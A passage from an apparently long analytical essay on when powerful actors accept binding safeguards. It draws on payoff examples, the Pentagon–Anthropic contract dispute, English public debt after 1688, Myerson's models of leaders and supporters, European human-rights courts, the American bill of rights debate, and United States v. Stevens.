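| A penalty of 100 for abuse, with certain detection | 10 | −40 |

An honest leader would pay a fee of up to 10, but a planner would pay up to 60, so any fee high enough to keep out the planner would also keep out the honest leader. Patell and Guest similarly argue that an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it will copy any show of restraint that requires sacrifice and wait for its opportunity.

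A penalty that applies only to abuse works better because it falls mainly on the planner, but it has to be large and likely enough to outweigh his gain. In the third row he signs happily. In the fourth he may also sign, but he will then not abuse the system and will settle for a gain of 10. His signature doesn't reveal whether he wanted to abuse the system, but this no longer matters because the penalty deters him. He would refuse this condition if he could get a similar system without it from another supplier, as the Pentagon hoped to do from Anthropic's competitors.

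The department's first agreement with OpenAI largely repeated existing law and policy, so a planner could have signed it as easily as anyone else. Fortune (2026) reports that many people doubted how much protection it offered, partly because intelligence agencies may process Americans' data when they collect it "incidentally". The amended clause limits some lawful surveillance, so it is better evidence of good intentions, but it is closer to the third row than the fourth because a breach would be hard to detect.

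Anthropic's conduct deserves the same scrutiny. Anthropic lost government business by holding to its two exceptions, and it cannot recover those losses by behaving well later. The losses are strong evidence that it valued the exceptions or its reputation for defending them, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave if it became powerful enough not to need that reputation.

### What a refuser could offer instead

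Someone who objects only to the wording of a limit can propose different wording. The alternative should still prevent the act that worries people; otherwise, someone planning that act could propose it too. Michael's offer to acknowledge existing law and give Anthropic a seat on an ethics board does not meet this standard, because someone planning the act could have made it without giving anything up. If the department feared losing commercial data about foreigners, it could have offered to ban the use of AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased records, with a narrow exception for named foreign intelligence targets.

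Someone who rejects a limit because a company set it can still support the same limit in law. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons clearly fall within Congress's powers. An official who agrees could name a bill he would support and follow its terms voluntarily until it passed. Anthropic also tried to address the objection. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, stated under oath that the company had offered a sentence disclaiming any right to "control or veto" the department's lawful operational decisions. That offer makes fear of a corporate veto a weaker explanation for continued refusal.

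If the two sides cannot agree on how much to trust each other, the refuser can back its promise by putting something valuable at risk. Patell and Guest discuss placing assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the refuser kept its promise. An honest refuser would only lose the use of the assets for a time and bear any risk of being wrongly found in breach. Patell and Guest concede that governments have little experience of such arrangements, and that a power shift could make even a large deposit too small to deter a breach.

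Asking a refuser to propose an alternative can also refine the original estimate. Suppose the refuser with a 25 percent chance of planning abuse is asked to draft a version she would sign. Suppose also that 95 percent of honest refusers would produce one that prevents the abuse, but only 10 percent of planners would. If she produces one, the estimate falls to about 3 percent, and if she doesn't, it rises to about 86 percent. A vague draft that any planner could accept should not be used to justify the lower estimate.

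## When does it pay a powerful actor to be bound?

A safeguard can benefit the leader it binds, though leaders who refuse one usually see it as a burden they would carry for others. A ruler may need lenders, soldiers or voters who will help him only if he can't turn on them afterwards. He may then lose more by keeping all his freedom than by giving up some of it.

### A ruler nobody will invest with

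Suppose an investor has 100 to put into a business in a ruler's territory, where it will grow to 150. The ruler promises to take 20 and leave her the other 130. Once the business has grown, though, he could take all of it.

| What happens | Ruler receives | Investor's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her money | 0 | 0 |
| She invests and he takes 20 | 20 | +30 |
| She invests and he takes everything | 150 | −100 |

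Once the investor has put in her money, the ruler can take either 20 or 150. She expects him to take 150, so she doesn't invest and he gets nothing. This is another case of time inconsistency. If he were unable to take more than 20, she would invest and he would get his 20. The limit only rules out taking 150, which he would never have had the chance to do without it, so he should be willing to pay up to 20 for it. A breakable limit would also work if breaking it carried a penalty worth 130 to him, because he would then gain nothing by taking the larger amount.

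The need to keep a good reputation might restrain a ruler as a limit would. Suppose a new investor arrives every year, but nobody will invest again once the ruler seizes a business. If he values next year's income at 95 percent of this year's, an endless series of yearly payments of 20 is worth 400 to him. That is more than the 150 he would gain from a seizure, so he keeps his word even without a constitution. Now suppose a war gives him a one in four chance of losing his throne each year. The same series is then worth only about 70, and he does better to take the 150.

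*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that concern for reputation often failed to bind the monarchs of early modern Europe, who broke their promises to lenders when an expensive war threatened their survival. Reputation can also fail when a ruler finds someone else to borrow from. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate there on a larger scale. To a lesser degree, the Pentagon also had alternatives in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the concerns it had.

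### England before and after 1688

England's early Stuart kings borrowed much as an unbound ruler would. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, refused to repay the loan and demanded an extension. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 percent without the lenders' consent, and repaid them only in 1628. Few people lent willingly on such terms, so the Crown obtained most of its loans by threat. In 1640 it seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety.

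Parliament's supporters drove out James II in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. The Crown then needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of a loan, and it could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against it. Parliament also began to set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 the government invited the subscribers to a large loan to form the Bank of England. Later loans went through the bank, which would have had to stop making payments if the government had stopped paying interest, so a king who cheated his old lenders would have had trouble spending his new loans.

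North and Weingast give two reasons why kings kept to this settlement. The threat of removal was believable, because Charles I and James II had both lost the throne. The king also benefited, because Parliament agreed to vote enough taxes to run the government, and William could fight the war he wanted against France. Parliament might have abused its new power just as the kings had, but it could spend money only on purposes the Crown proposed, and neither controlled the courts.

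Borrowing grew quickly. The government owed about £1 million in 1688, or 2 to 3 percent of national income. By 1697 it owed £16.7 million, or about 40 percent, and by 1720 it owed £54 million. Investors took up a third of the Bank of England's first loan on the first day and all of it within a fortnight. Interest rates eventually fell. The government paid 14 percent on its first big long-term loans in 1693 and 1694, between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and 3 percent in the 1730s.

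### How much of this did the limits cause?

The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks. The first loan at 14 percent dates from January 1693, about four years after the revolution, so the whole decline from 14 to 3 percent happened under the new constitution. If the new limits had reassured lenders at once, the government should not have had to pay 14 percent.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution of 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that lenders were reacting to events across Europe. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier working paper, they reported that the extra interest lenders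 demanded for the risk of lending to Britain even rose in the decades after the revolution.

The economic historian Gregory Clark raised a different doubt, about whether the revolution made property in general much safer. If it had, people should have accepted lower returns on private assets such as land. Clark found no such drop around 1688, which suggests that ordinary property was already fairly safe from the Crown. If so, the new limits mainly benefited the people who lent to the king.

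The political scientist David Stasavage questioned how much a veto protects lenders. Parliament could veto a king's attempt to cancel a debt, but lenders also had to believe that it would keep voting the taxes needed to pay the interest. That depended on who controlled Parliament. Stasavage found that the government's credit was better when the Whigs, the party closer to the financiers, were firmly in charge.

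These objections weaken the evidence from falling interest rates more than the evidence from growing borrowing. A government at war wants more money, but lenders have to agree to provide it, and nobody had lent the Stuarts anything close to £16.7 million. The new limits, together with reliable taxes and a friendly majority in Parliament, probably helped the Crown borrow much more within a few years, though borrowing became cheap only a generation later.

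Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run. A leader who expects to hold office for four years therefore has less reason to accept a limit on her power, because she would bear the inconvenience immediately and leave most of the reward to her successors.

### Supporters who can bring a leader down

England already had a parliament that could act against the king. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) asks how a leader could bind himself without such an institution. In his model, a leader recruits captains to conquer an island and then defend it against challengers, who arrive at random. The captains fight only if they expect to be paid afterwards. Between battles the leader doesn't need them, so he is tempted not to pay.

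Whether they trust him depends on what would happen if he cheated one of them. Myerson compares three arrangements:

- Under an absolute leader, only the cheated captain withdraws his support, because the others do not find out.
- In a weak court, the captains meet and talk, so they all desert the leader and he loses to the next challenger.
- In a strong court, the captains' loss of confidence brings the leader down immediately.

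In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. People discount future income at 5 percent a year. When every contender has a strong court, each recruits 30 captains and promises each captain 2.5 a year, so the winner pays out 75 of his 90 and keeps 15.

If he keeps his promise, his position in peacetime is worth 100. This is his 15 a year divided by 0.15, the discount rate plus the one in ten chance each year that a challenger will defeat him. If he cheats his captains in a weak court, he keeps the full 90 a year until the next challenger arrives. Every challenge now ends his rule, so the divisor rises to 0.25 and his position is worth 360. He would cheat, so no captain will join him. In a strong court, cheating is worth nothing because he falls at once, so he prefers to keep his promise and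 the captains can believe him.

Leaders who want to win have a selfish reason to give their supporters the means to overthrow them. In the example of the battle for the island, a contender with a strong court starts with an even chance of winning a position worth 100, so his prospects are worth 50. A contender who can't be removed has no captains, and his prospects are worth nothing. An absolute leader can't raise any force once his rivals have more than about 12 captains, and a leader with a weak court can't once they have more than about 16.

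The arrangement protects only the captains. A leader could pay them faithfully and rob everybody else on the island, and Myerson says explicitly that the contract is between the leader and his active supporters, not the general population. In a related model of Myerson's, a ruler also protects the people whose help he wants, in this case private investors, because their investment would increase his tax revenue. If people are free to speak and organise, seizing an investor's assets could cause a scandal that threatens the ruler's position. He may allow those freedoms anyway, because investors are afraid to put money into a country whose ruler runs no such risk.

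Many dictatorships have institutions that look like a court of this kind but can't remove anybody. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other elites access to the state, which makes those elites potential challengers. By that test, the seat on an ethics board that Emil Michael offered Anthropic would not have constrained the Pentagon, because it would have given the company a hearing but no power over officials.

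### A president who wants the public's trust

Democratic leaders often need trust more than money or soldiers. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) begin with the problem that a badly motivated president will say everything a well-motivated one would. Voters and legislators can't tell the two apart, so they may deny a well-motivated president powers they would have given him if they had known his motives.

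Suppose voters think there is a 70 percent chance that the president is honest. An emergency power would do 10 units of good if he is honest and 40 units of harm if he is not. The voters expect 7 units of good and 12 of harm, so they refuse to grant it. Now suppose the president agrees to an independent monitor who would limit the harm to 10 units but also slow an honest president down, reducing the good to 8. The voters then expect 5.6 units of good and 3 of harm, so they grant the power. An honest president therefore gets a slightly weaker power instead of none.

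Posner and Vermeule suggest several ways for a president to bind himself. He can set up independent commissions, appoint members of the other party, choose policies that his own party dislikes, act abroad only alongside other countries, make his decisions more openly, or accept strict liability for abuses. Franklin Roosevelt put two prominent Republicans, Henry Stimson and Frank Knox, in charge of the army and the navy. They had inside information and could have raised the alarm if his war strategy had departed too far from the public interest. When Harry Truman needed to persuade a war-weary country that the Soviet Union was dangerous, he allied himself with Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator who had once opposed foreign commitments. Vandenberg's support made the warning more believable.

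Both presidents gave up some control to gain this trust. Truman had to consult the Republicans and let them influence his policy. Posner and Vermeule consider loss of control the main drawback of credibility, and they don't think every device works in every situation.

They prefer these devices partly because they doubt that Congress and the courts can watch a president closely enough. In the mid-2000s Congress had about 30,000 staff to oversee an executive branch with 2.6 million civilian employees and almost 1.4 million active-duty troops. Judges know even less about secret programmes and depend largely on what the parties tell them.

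Most of the devices are weaker than a binding constraint, though. A president can dismiss a cabinet member from the other party, and only the embarrassment of doing so restrains him. The argument also assumes that he needs someone's permission. Posner and Vermeule point out that a president gains effective freedom when Congress is too divided to overrule him. He then has little reason to make concessions in return for freedom he already has. The Pentagon regarded buying Americans' location data as lawful, so it did not need new powers from Congress to do it. Only its AI suppliers had something to offer in exchange for a promise not to analyse such data.

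### Why new democracies wanted a court and old ones did not

Governments have sometimes accepted outside judges even when nobody offered them loans or extra powers. Moravcsik (2000), in *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, studied the negotiations in 1949 and 1950 that produced the European Convention on Human Rights. Whether the convention had any force depended on two proposals, one to require every member to accept the jurisdiction of an international court and one to let individuals bring complaints against their own governments.

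One might expect the countries with the longest democratic traditions to have led the campaign for these proposals. Most of them resisted.

| Type of government | Wanted both powers to be compulsory | Opposed one or both, or abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic since before 1920 | Belgium | Britain, Denmark, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden |
| Newly democratic | Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, West Germany | None |
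| Not yet securely democratic | None | Greece, Turkey |

Moravcsik explains the pattern by weighing each government's loss of some freedom to make its own laws against what it feared. A new democracy might accept the loss because fascists or communists could take power there and abolish its citizens' rights, and a foreign court would make it harder to do that quietly. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, the leading French advocate of the convention, asked whether fascism would have triumphed in Italy if an international court had tried the murder of the politician Giacomo Matteotti. He also had reason to fear for France, where the Communist Party had more electoral support than any other party.

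Britain's leaders did not fear a dictatorship at home. They also thought their record was excellent, and the Foreign Office told the cabinet in a memorandum that the convention conflicted with existing law only in "a small number of comparatively trivial cases". So by their own account, the court would have required little of them. But the Foreign Office's legal adviser was "dead against anything like an international court" that individuals could petition, and the lord chancellor wrote that any student of British legal institutions must recoil from the draft with "a feeling of horror". The foreign secretary told his negotiators to block compulsory acceptance of petitions even if Britain was alone in opposing it.

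Their objections were mostly small. The lord chancellor worried, for instance, that judges might lose the power to jail litigants who threw eggs at them. Moravcsik thinks other governments had similar worries, but that Britain differed because nobody there could see any benefit that might outweigh them. Without one, even a trivial inconvenience was enough reason to refuse. The British case is useful for judging modern refusals because it shows an actor with a good record and no apparent plan to do wrong rejecting a limit it thought it already met.

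Britain signed only after making both powers optional. It also asked for the right to leave the convention on six months' notice.

This pattern comes from one negotiation among fifteen governments, and it is unclear how far it extends. Across a wider range of countries and treaties, the example and pressure of other states may better explain which governments sign than fear of a dictatorship does. Even in Europe, the theory explains how the system began better than how it later grew. Over the following five decades, every western European government accepted the optional powers, though most had become more confident in their own democracies. Moravcsik suspects that membership encouraged citizens to demand more enforcement, as British officials had feared it would.

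### Courts as insurance for people who expect to lose

A governing party may fear an ordinary election defeat as well as a dictatorship. Ginsburg, in *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, compares a court that can strike down laws to an insurance policy for politicians. The court can block what they want while they govern, but it also protects them from the winners when they lose.

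Suppose a court would leave a party worse off by 10 units during a term in government and better off by 30 during a term in opposition. If the party has a 60 percent chance of winning the next election, its expected loss is 6 and its expected gain is 12, so it should support the court. If it has a 90 percent chance, its expected loss is 9 and its expected gain is only 3, so it should not. The expected loss and gain are equal at 75 percent. The party's opinion of its own honesty doesn't affect the calculation, because it would support the court to protect itself from a rival in government.

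Ginsburg's theory predicts that politicians will create stronger courts when they are less certain who will win elections. He tested it on eastern Europe by comparing the design of constitutional courts with the strength of the largest party in each legislature. *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applies the theory to Taiwan, Korea and Mongolia, where constitutional courts became a real constraint on government, even though authoritarian rulers in the region had used law as a tool for ruling.

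*Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2014) reported a much larger test, using data on 204 countries between 1781 and 2011. Domestic electoral politics largely explained when countries gave courts the power to review laws. The study found no general evidence that countries did so because of new ideas about rights, because federal states needed a way to settle disputes between levels of government, or because their neighbours had done the same. The result supports the insurance theory, but a statistical pattern across two centuries can't show what particular politicians were thinking.

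A court works as insurance against losing power only if the winners obey it. A party that expects them to ignore the court has no reason to accept its rulings now. A leader who fears prison after losing power may also prefer to avoid losing it, as many of the presidents who evaded their term limits did. The insurance theory fits best where defeat is likely but survivable, and where defying a judge would harm the next government.

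### Who joined the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court can prosecute individuals, including heads of government, for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In a 2010 study, Beth Simmons and Allison Danner found that two groups of countries had joined it most readily: peaceful countries whose citizens were unlikely ever to face charges, and countries with recent civil wars and weak institutions for holding their own leaders to account. Countries that had violent conflicts but reasonably good courts and elections were more hesitant.

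By joining the court, the peaceful countries accepted a safeguard that would apply only under conditions they never expected to meet. The court also takes up a case only when national authorities are unwilling or unable to deal with it properly, so it seldom affects a government whose own courts work. This may explain why countries such as Sweden and Norway joined easily, although they had resisted a European court that would review their everyday laws.

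The governments with recent civil wars took a bigger risk. Simmons and Danner argue that they did so because nobody at home would have believed a mere promise to stop committing atrocities. By exposing themselves to prosecution, they gave rebels and civilians some reason to believe it. In these countries, joining was correlated with tentative steps towards peace. But governments that already wanted peace may have been more willing to join, so membership may not have caused those steps.

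Powerful democracies that fight abroad were among the hardest to persuade. Moravcsik notes that the United States, France and Israel caused the most difficulty in the negotiations. France was the last major power to support the treaty, and the United States and Israel opposed it, as did China. Soldiers from these three democracies were more likely than Sweden's to be accused, fairly or not, and their governments trusted their own courts. They also had little need to convince anybody that they could keep a promise.

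### What a lasting lead would change

Three conditions give a leader a self-interested reason to accept a limit: she needs help from people who can withhold it, she might lose power and want protection from her successor, and somebody outside her control can enforce the limit. The balance between the first two varies. William III needed lenders, whereas the new democracies of 1950 mainly feared their own extremists. The third is harder to do without, because a leader who badly needs help or fears defeat still gains nothing from a promise that nobody can hold her to.

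The first two reasons to accept a limit are weaker for an actor that expects a lasting lead. Once it no longer needs lenders, allies or suppliers, it has no need to win their help by accepting a limit. If it never expects to be in opposition, it doesn't need the protection that limits would give it there. A growing lead may also make it too powerful for the enforcer to constrain, which is the power shift that worries Patell and Guest.

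Myerson's model gives a sense of how quickly promises can lose their value when challenges become rare. In a weak court, the share of his revenue that a leader can credibly promise to his supporters is at most

p × λ / (δ + λ),

where p is his chance of winning a battle, λ is the expected number of challenges each year, and δ is the discount rate. With even odds, a discount rate of 5 percent and a challenge every five years, he can promise up to 40 percent. If a challenge comes only once a century, he can promise about 8 percent. His supporters know that he may not need them again in their lifetimes.

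In the model, a strong court still works when outside challenges are rare, because the captains can remove the leader without waiting for a challenger. A government or company far ahead of its rivals may therefore remain answerable to its own officials, engineers or shareholders, if it needs them and they can act together. An AI developer whose models could replace most of its engineers would be less constrained by them.

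If these arguments are right, an actor confident of a lasting lead will tend to refuse durable limits, or to prefer limits that expire or that it can lift alone, whether or not it is honest. Such a refusal is therefore weak evidence of a plan to do wrong. Principle or public pressure can still lead an actor to accept a limit that doesn't benefit it, as the later history of the European convention suggests.

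A limit is easiest to obtain while the future leader still needs help and nobody knows who it will be. Rivals who are unsure of winning have a reason to want rules for the winner, much as parties before a close election have a reason to want a court. But overconfidence can lead them to reject such rules. Suppose three companies are competing for a decisive lead, and each stands to gain and lose as much as the party in the insurance example, so it should support limits unless its chance of winning is above 75 percent. If each puts its own chance at 80 percent, all three will refuse, although at least two of them must be greatly overestimating their chances.

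## How have constitution-makers, courts and parliaments answered promises of restraint?

Americans argued about limits on their federal government before anyone held office in it. The Philadelphia convention drafted a constitution in the summer of 1787, and the states then had to decide whether to ratify it. The draft had no bill of rights (a list of things the government may not do to people), though many state constitutions had one. The dispute over this omission lasted until 1791, and both sides made claims that officials and companies still make.

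### The case that a bill of rights was needless

*James Wilson's Speech in the Pennsylvania State House Yard*, given on 6 October 1787, was the first public speech by a framer in defence of the US Constitution. Wilson argued that a state needed a list of rights because its legislature had every power the state's constitution did not withhold. Congress, he said, would have only the powers the Constitution gave it. Since it had no power over newspapers, a clause protecting the press would be "superfluous and absurd". The clause might even do harm, because readers could take it to imply that Congress had such a power. Almost forty newspapers reprinted the speech.

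Alexander Hamilton, in *Federalist, no. 84*, published in May 1788, went further and called bills of rights dangerous, because ambitious men could cite a ban on restricting the press as a "plausible pretence" for claiming a power to regulate it. He argued that bills of rights began as bargains between kings and their subjects, and that a people who choose their own rulers "surrender nothing". He also thought the usual phrases were too vague to stop anyone, since a legislature could tax newspapers heavily and deny that it had touched their liberty. He concluded that the press would be safe only while public opinion protected it.

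This redundancy claim is stronger than the Pentagon's because Wilson and Hamilton relied on a lack of legal power, whereas Emil Michael relied partly on policies his own department could rewrite. Wilson and Hamilton's two claims are also consistent, since a clause can be unnecessary and still mislead people.

Supporters of the constitution also relied on trust, though less openly. Wilson had "the fullest confidence" that Congress would look after jury trials in civil cases. A newspaper critic writing as Brutus, Jr. thought one of the two weightiest arguments for the constitution was that its authors were "an illustrious band of patriots".

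### Why opponents would not rely on good rulers

Within a month, another writer, known only as Brutus, found a flaw in Wilson's argument. His essay of 1 November 1787 appears in *Brutus and Publius on a Bill of Rights* (2025), a collection by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution. Brutus pointed out that the draft already forbade Congress to grant titles of nobility, or to punish people for acts that were legal when they did them, though no clause gave it the power to do either. Either Wilson was wrong or these bans were pointless. If they were needed, Congress must have implied powers, and other rights needed protection from those powers too. Hamilton later weakened Wilson's argument further by citing the same bans as proof that the constitution was already a bill of rights.

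Brutus's argument for a bill of rights did not depend on thinking badly of anyone in particular. He wrote that rulers "have the same propensities as other men", and the constitution was meant for "generations yet unborn", whose rulers nobody could yet judge. But he ended by suspecting that people who called a bill of rights less necessary were "wilfully endeavouring to deceive" the public. He inferred bad intent from their refusal, and he was wrong about at least one of them, since James Madison later drafted the amendments himself.

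Patrick Henry made the argument about character more forcefully at Virginia's ratifying convention. In the speech printed as *Patrick Henry in the Virginia Convention*, he complained that all the constitution's good qualities depended on officeholders being honest. He then described what would now be called a power shift, in which a president who broke the law would have to choose between standing trial and using the army to make himself king. Henry thought the fear of punishment would push the president towards the army, and asked what force could then punish him. He overstated his case when he claimed that peoples who relied on good rulers had lost their liberty "with absolute certainty", since his argument needed only a modest chance of that loss.

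Hamilton borrowed the general principle from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man "a knave", though he admitted it was strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact". He reasoned that most people care about their honour, but a politician can count on his own party to approve of whatever helps the party. He added that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, it will act as if none of them had any public spirit.

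Hume's version is a good answer to a leader who feels insulted, because it assumes that she is probably honest. It doesn't settle how much protection is worth having, since a charity that took the maxim literally would have to keep adding signatories to watch the existing ones.

### What changed Madison's mind

Madison's view was at first closer to Wilson's than to Henry's. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788, he wrote that he had always favoured a bill of rights but had never thought its absence "a material defect", for four reasons. He thought Wilson was partly right about reserved powers. He worried that the public might define some rights too narrowly, especially freedom of religion. He thought the federal government's limited powers and the states' jealous watch over it gave some protection. He also believed that bills of rights failed when people most needed them.

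Madison had seen "overbearing majorities" in every state repeatedly break through the "parchment barriers" of written rights, a phrase he had used in *Federalist 48* for written boundaries between the branches of government. He thought a declaration of rights could restrain a king because the nation was stronger than the king and could unite around the text. In a republic the majority already held the power, so there was nobody stronger to appeal to. He still saw two uses for a bill of rights. Its principles might gradually become part of how citizens thought, and people could point to it if officials ever turned against the public.

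He also warned against absolute limits, arguing that no written ban would stop a frightened country from detaining people without trial during a rebellion, and that repeated breaches in emergencies would weaken the ban in ordinary times. For monopolies such as patents, he suggested letting the public cancel the privilege at a price fixed in advance, a kind of escape clause that Susanne Lohmann modelled some two centuries later.

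By January 1789 Madison was running for Congress against James Monroe, in a Virginia district where people had heard that he opposed all amendments. He denied it in a letter of 2 January to George Eve, a Baptist minister. He said that demands for changes could have wrecked the constitution while the states were still deciding whether to ratify it. "Circumstances are now changed", he wrote, because eleven states had ratified it. He argued that moderate amendments would now be safe, would satisfy well-meaning opponents and would give liberty some extra protection. He freely admitted that he had never seen in the constitution the serious dangers that alarmed other people.

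Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, replied on 15 March 1789 that Madison had left out an argument for a bill of rights, the "legal check" it puts into the hands of judges. He conceded that such a declaration would sometimes fail, but argued that one more brace will often hold up a building that would otherwise fall. An unnecessary limit might cramp the government, he wrote, but that harm would be "shortlived, moderate, and reparable", while the harm from a missing limit would be permanent.

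The comparison between a bad limit and a lost liberty is useful, but it is too favourable to constitutional limits. Suppose each mistake does a country 10 units of harm a year. If people can repeal a bad limit after three years, it does 30 units of harm, whereas a liberty lost for a century does 1,000. But amending the American constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, so a bad limit in it may also last a century.

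In a speech to the House of Representatives on 8 June 1789, Madison answered the case against a bill of rights, which he had once half accepted. He argued that even a government that keeps to its listed powers can use them abusively, because Congress may pass any law that is "necessary and proper" for its purposes. It might decide that collecting taxes required general warrants, which let officers search without naming a suspect or a place. Madison said that one of the most plausible objections he had heard, similar to Hamilton's, was that listing some rights would endanger the rest. To meet it, he added a clause stating that the list must not weaken other rights or enlarge the government's powers. This clause became the Ninth Amendment.

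Several states wanted a declaration in the constitution that they kept the powers not given to the federal government. Madison granted that this might be unnecessary, but said "there can be no harm in making such a declaration" if everyone agreed that it was true. His reply also applies to Michael's statement to reporters that the law already barred both of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude.

Madison even proposed a safeguard against an abuse he did not expect. Congress sets its own pay, and he thought this was perhaps the power it was least likely to misuse. He still saw "a seeming impropriety" in letting anyone take public money for himself without control, so he proposed that no change in pay should take effect until after the next election. The states did not finish ratifying this amendment until 1992.

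According to a George Washington University exhibit, Madison became the amendments' leading advocate mainly for political reasons, though Jefferson's arguments also influenced him. The letters support this. Madison's view of the danger had hardly changed, but he now had voters to satisfy, and North Carolina and Rhode Island were still outside the union. Jefferson's influence shows in Madison's new confidence that a written list of rights would achieve something. In June 1789 Madison predicted that independent courts would be "an impenetrable bulwark" for the listed rights, an argument he had not made in his letter of the previous October. Congress proposed twelve amendments in September 1789, and the states had ratified ten of them by 15 December 1791, according to Milestone Documents.

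### The Sedition Act

The assurance that Congress had no power over the press lasted less than eleven years. In July 1798, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the president or on itself. The Federalists, the party in power, prosecuted dozens of people, targeting newspaper editors who supported Jefferson's party in particular. The First Amendment did not stop them. Monticello's *Kentucky and Virginia Resolutions* notes that every federal judge was a Federalist. The legal check Jefferson had relied on therefore failed at its first serious test.

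Jefferson, by then vice president, secretly drafted a protest for Kentucky's legislature. The *Kentucky Resolutions*, which the legislature adopted in November 1798, called confidence "the parent of despotism" and held that free government "is founded in jealousy". In the best-known line, found in his own copy, Jefferson urged people to stop talking of confidence in man and "bind him down from mischief by the chains of the constitution". No other state supported the resolutions, and ten openly disapproved. The matter ended when Jefferson won the presidency in 1800 and the Act expired the following March.

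The Federalists who passed the Sedition Act of 1798 do not seem to have trusted their rivals with the power it created. They set it to expire the day before the next presidential term began, and they protected the president and Congress from criticism but not the vice president, their opponent Thomas Jefferson. Jefferson was not entirely consistent either. In 1803, as president, he wrote to the governor of Pennsylvania that "a few prosecutions" of the worst newspapers would do some good. He meant prosecutions in state courts, which fitted his view that only federal power over the press was forbidden, though editors could be punished in either system.

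### Whom does a constitution bind?

Political theorists have often described a constitution as a people's promise to itself. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). His *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes an early political use of the story by Spinoza, who argued that the fundamental laws are a king's permanent decrees, so ministers who refuse an unlawful command are obeying him.

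By 2000 Elster no longer saw constitutions mainly as a form of self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

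The American record mostly supports Elster's later view that constitution-makers usually try to bind others, not themselves. Madison wanted to restrain majorities, and the Constitution's opponents wanted to restrain a Congress they did not expect to control. The amendment on congressional pay is an exception, since Madison was limiting a power that he and his listeners held. This matters for leaders who refuse safeguards because most of them are being asked to accept restraints that someone else proposed, whereas Ulysses asked to be tied up.

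If constitutions mostly bind others, they need a better defence than the story of Ulysses binding himself. Stephen Holmes asks in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. Jefferson raised the same question in 1789. He calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution should expire after that time.

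Holmes answers that constitutional rules enable people to act as well as restrain them. The rules of grammar limit how people may arrange words, but without them nobody could say anything complicated. Similarly, a people cannot decide anything by voting until some rule settles who votes, when, and how officials count the votes. A generation that constantly had to reopen these questions would govern itself less effectively. The argument works well for election dates and free speech. It is harder to extend to a limit on a particular weapon or surveillance method, because voters could change such a limit without damaging their ability to vote.

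The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the analogy in the 1990s. He accepts that a man who hands over his car keys before drinking has bound himself sensibly, because he would ask for them back only in a state he already distrusts. Waldron then imagines a woman, Bridget, who decides after long doubt to believe in a personal God. She locks up her theology library and gives the key to a friend, with orders never to return it. Months later her doubts revive and she asks for the key. If the friend refuses, he is siding with one of her considered opinions against another rather than protecting her from weakness.

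Waldron thinks disputes about rights are usually like Bridget's case. Citizens disagree in good faith, and they already disagreed when the limit was written, so entrenching a right may let one generation's majority overrule a later one. Unlike ropes, judges also have to decide what the limit means. The two courts that ruled on Anthropic's exclusion, for example, interpreted much the same events in opposite ways.

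In *Ulysses Unbound*, a magazine article that shares its title with Elster's book, the international relations scholar Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. One possible answer is to consider who would be hurt if they chose wrongly. *Constitutional Precommitment* (2009) argues that a community that systematically discriminates against some of its members no longer governs itself, because it has split into two groups, one ruling the other. A ban on using police records against opposition candidates guards against such a split, so Waldron's objection has little force there. The objection has more force against a permanent ban on autonomous weapons, because reasonable people disagree about these weapons and the technology is changing. An ordinary statute that legislators can later amend would suit that case better.

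### When a government promises to use a law responsibly

Judges usually face the narrower question of whether an official's assurance can save a law that is too broad. The US Supreme Court considered this in *United States v. Stevens* (2010). In 1999, Congress had made it a crime to sell depictions of animals being illegally wounded or killed. It was targeting "crush videos", in which women trample small animals to death for viewers with a sexual fetish. Prosecutors used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold films of dogfights, and a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

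The law covered much more than crush videos. Hunting is illegal in Washington, D.C., so a shop there might have committed a crime by selling an ordinary hunting film. The government replied that it would prosecute only extreme cruelty. The Court struck the law down under the First Amendment by eight votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the amendment does not leave citizens "at the mercy of noblesse oblige", and that the Court would not uphold an unconstitutional law just because the government promised to use it responsibly.

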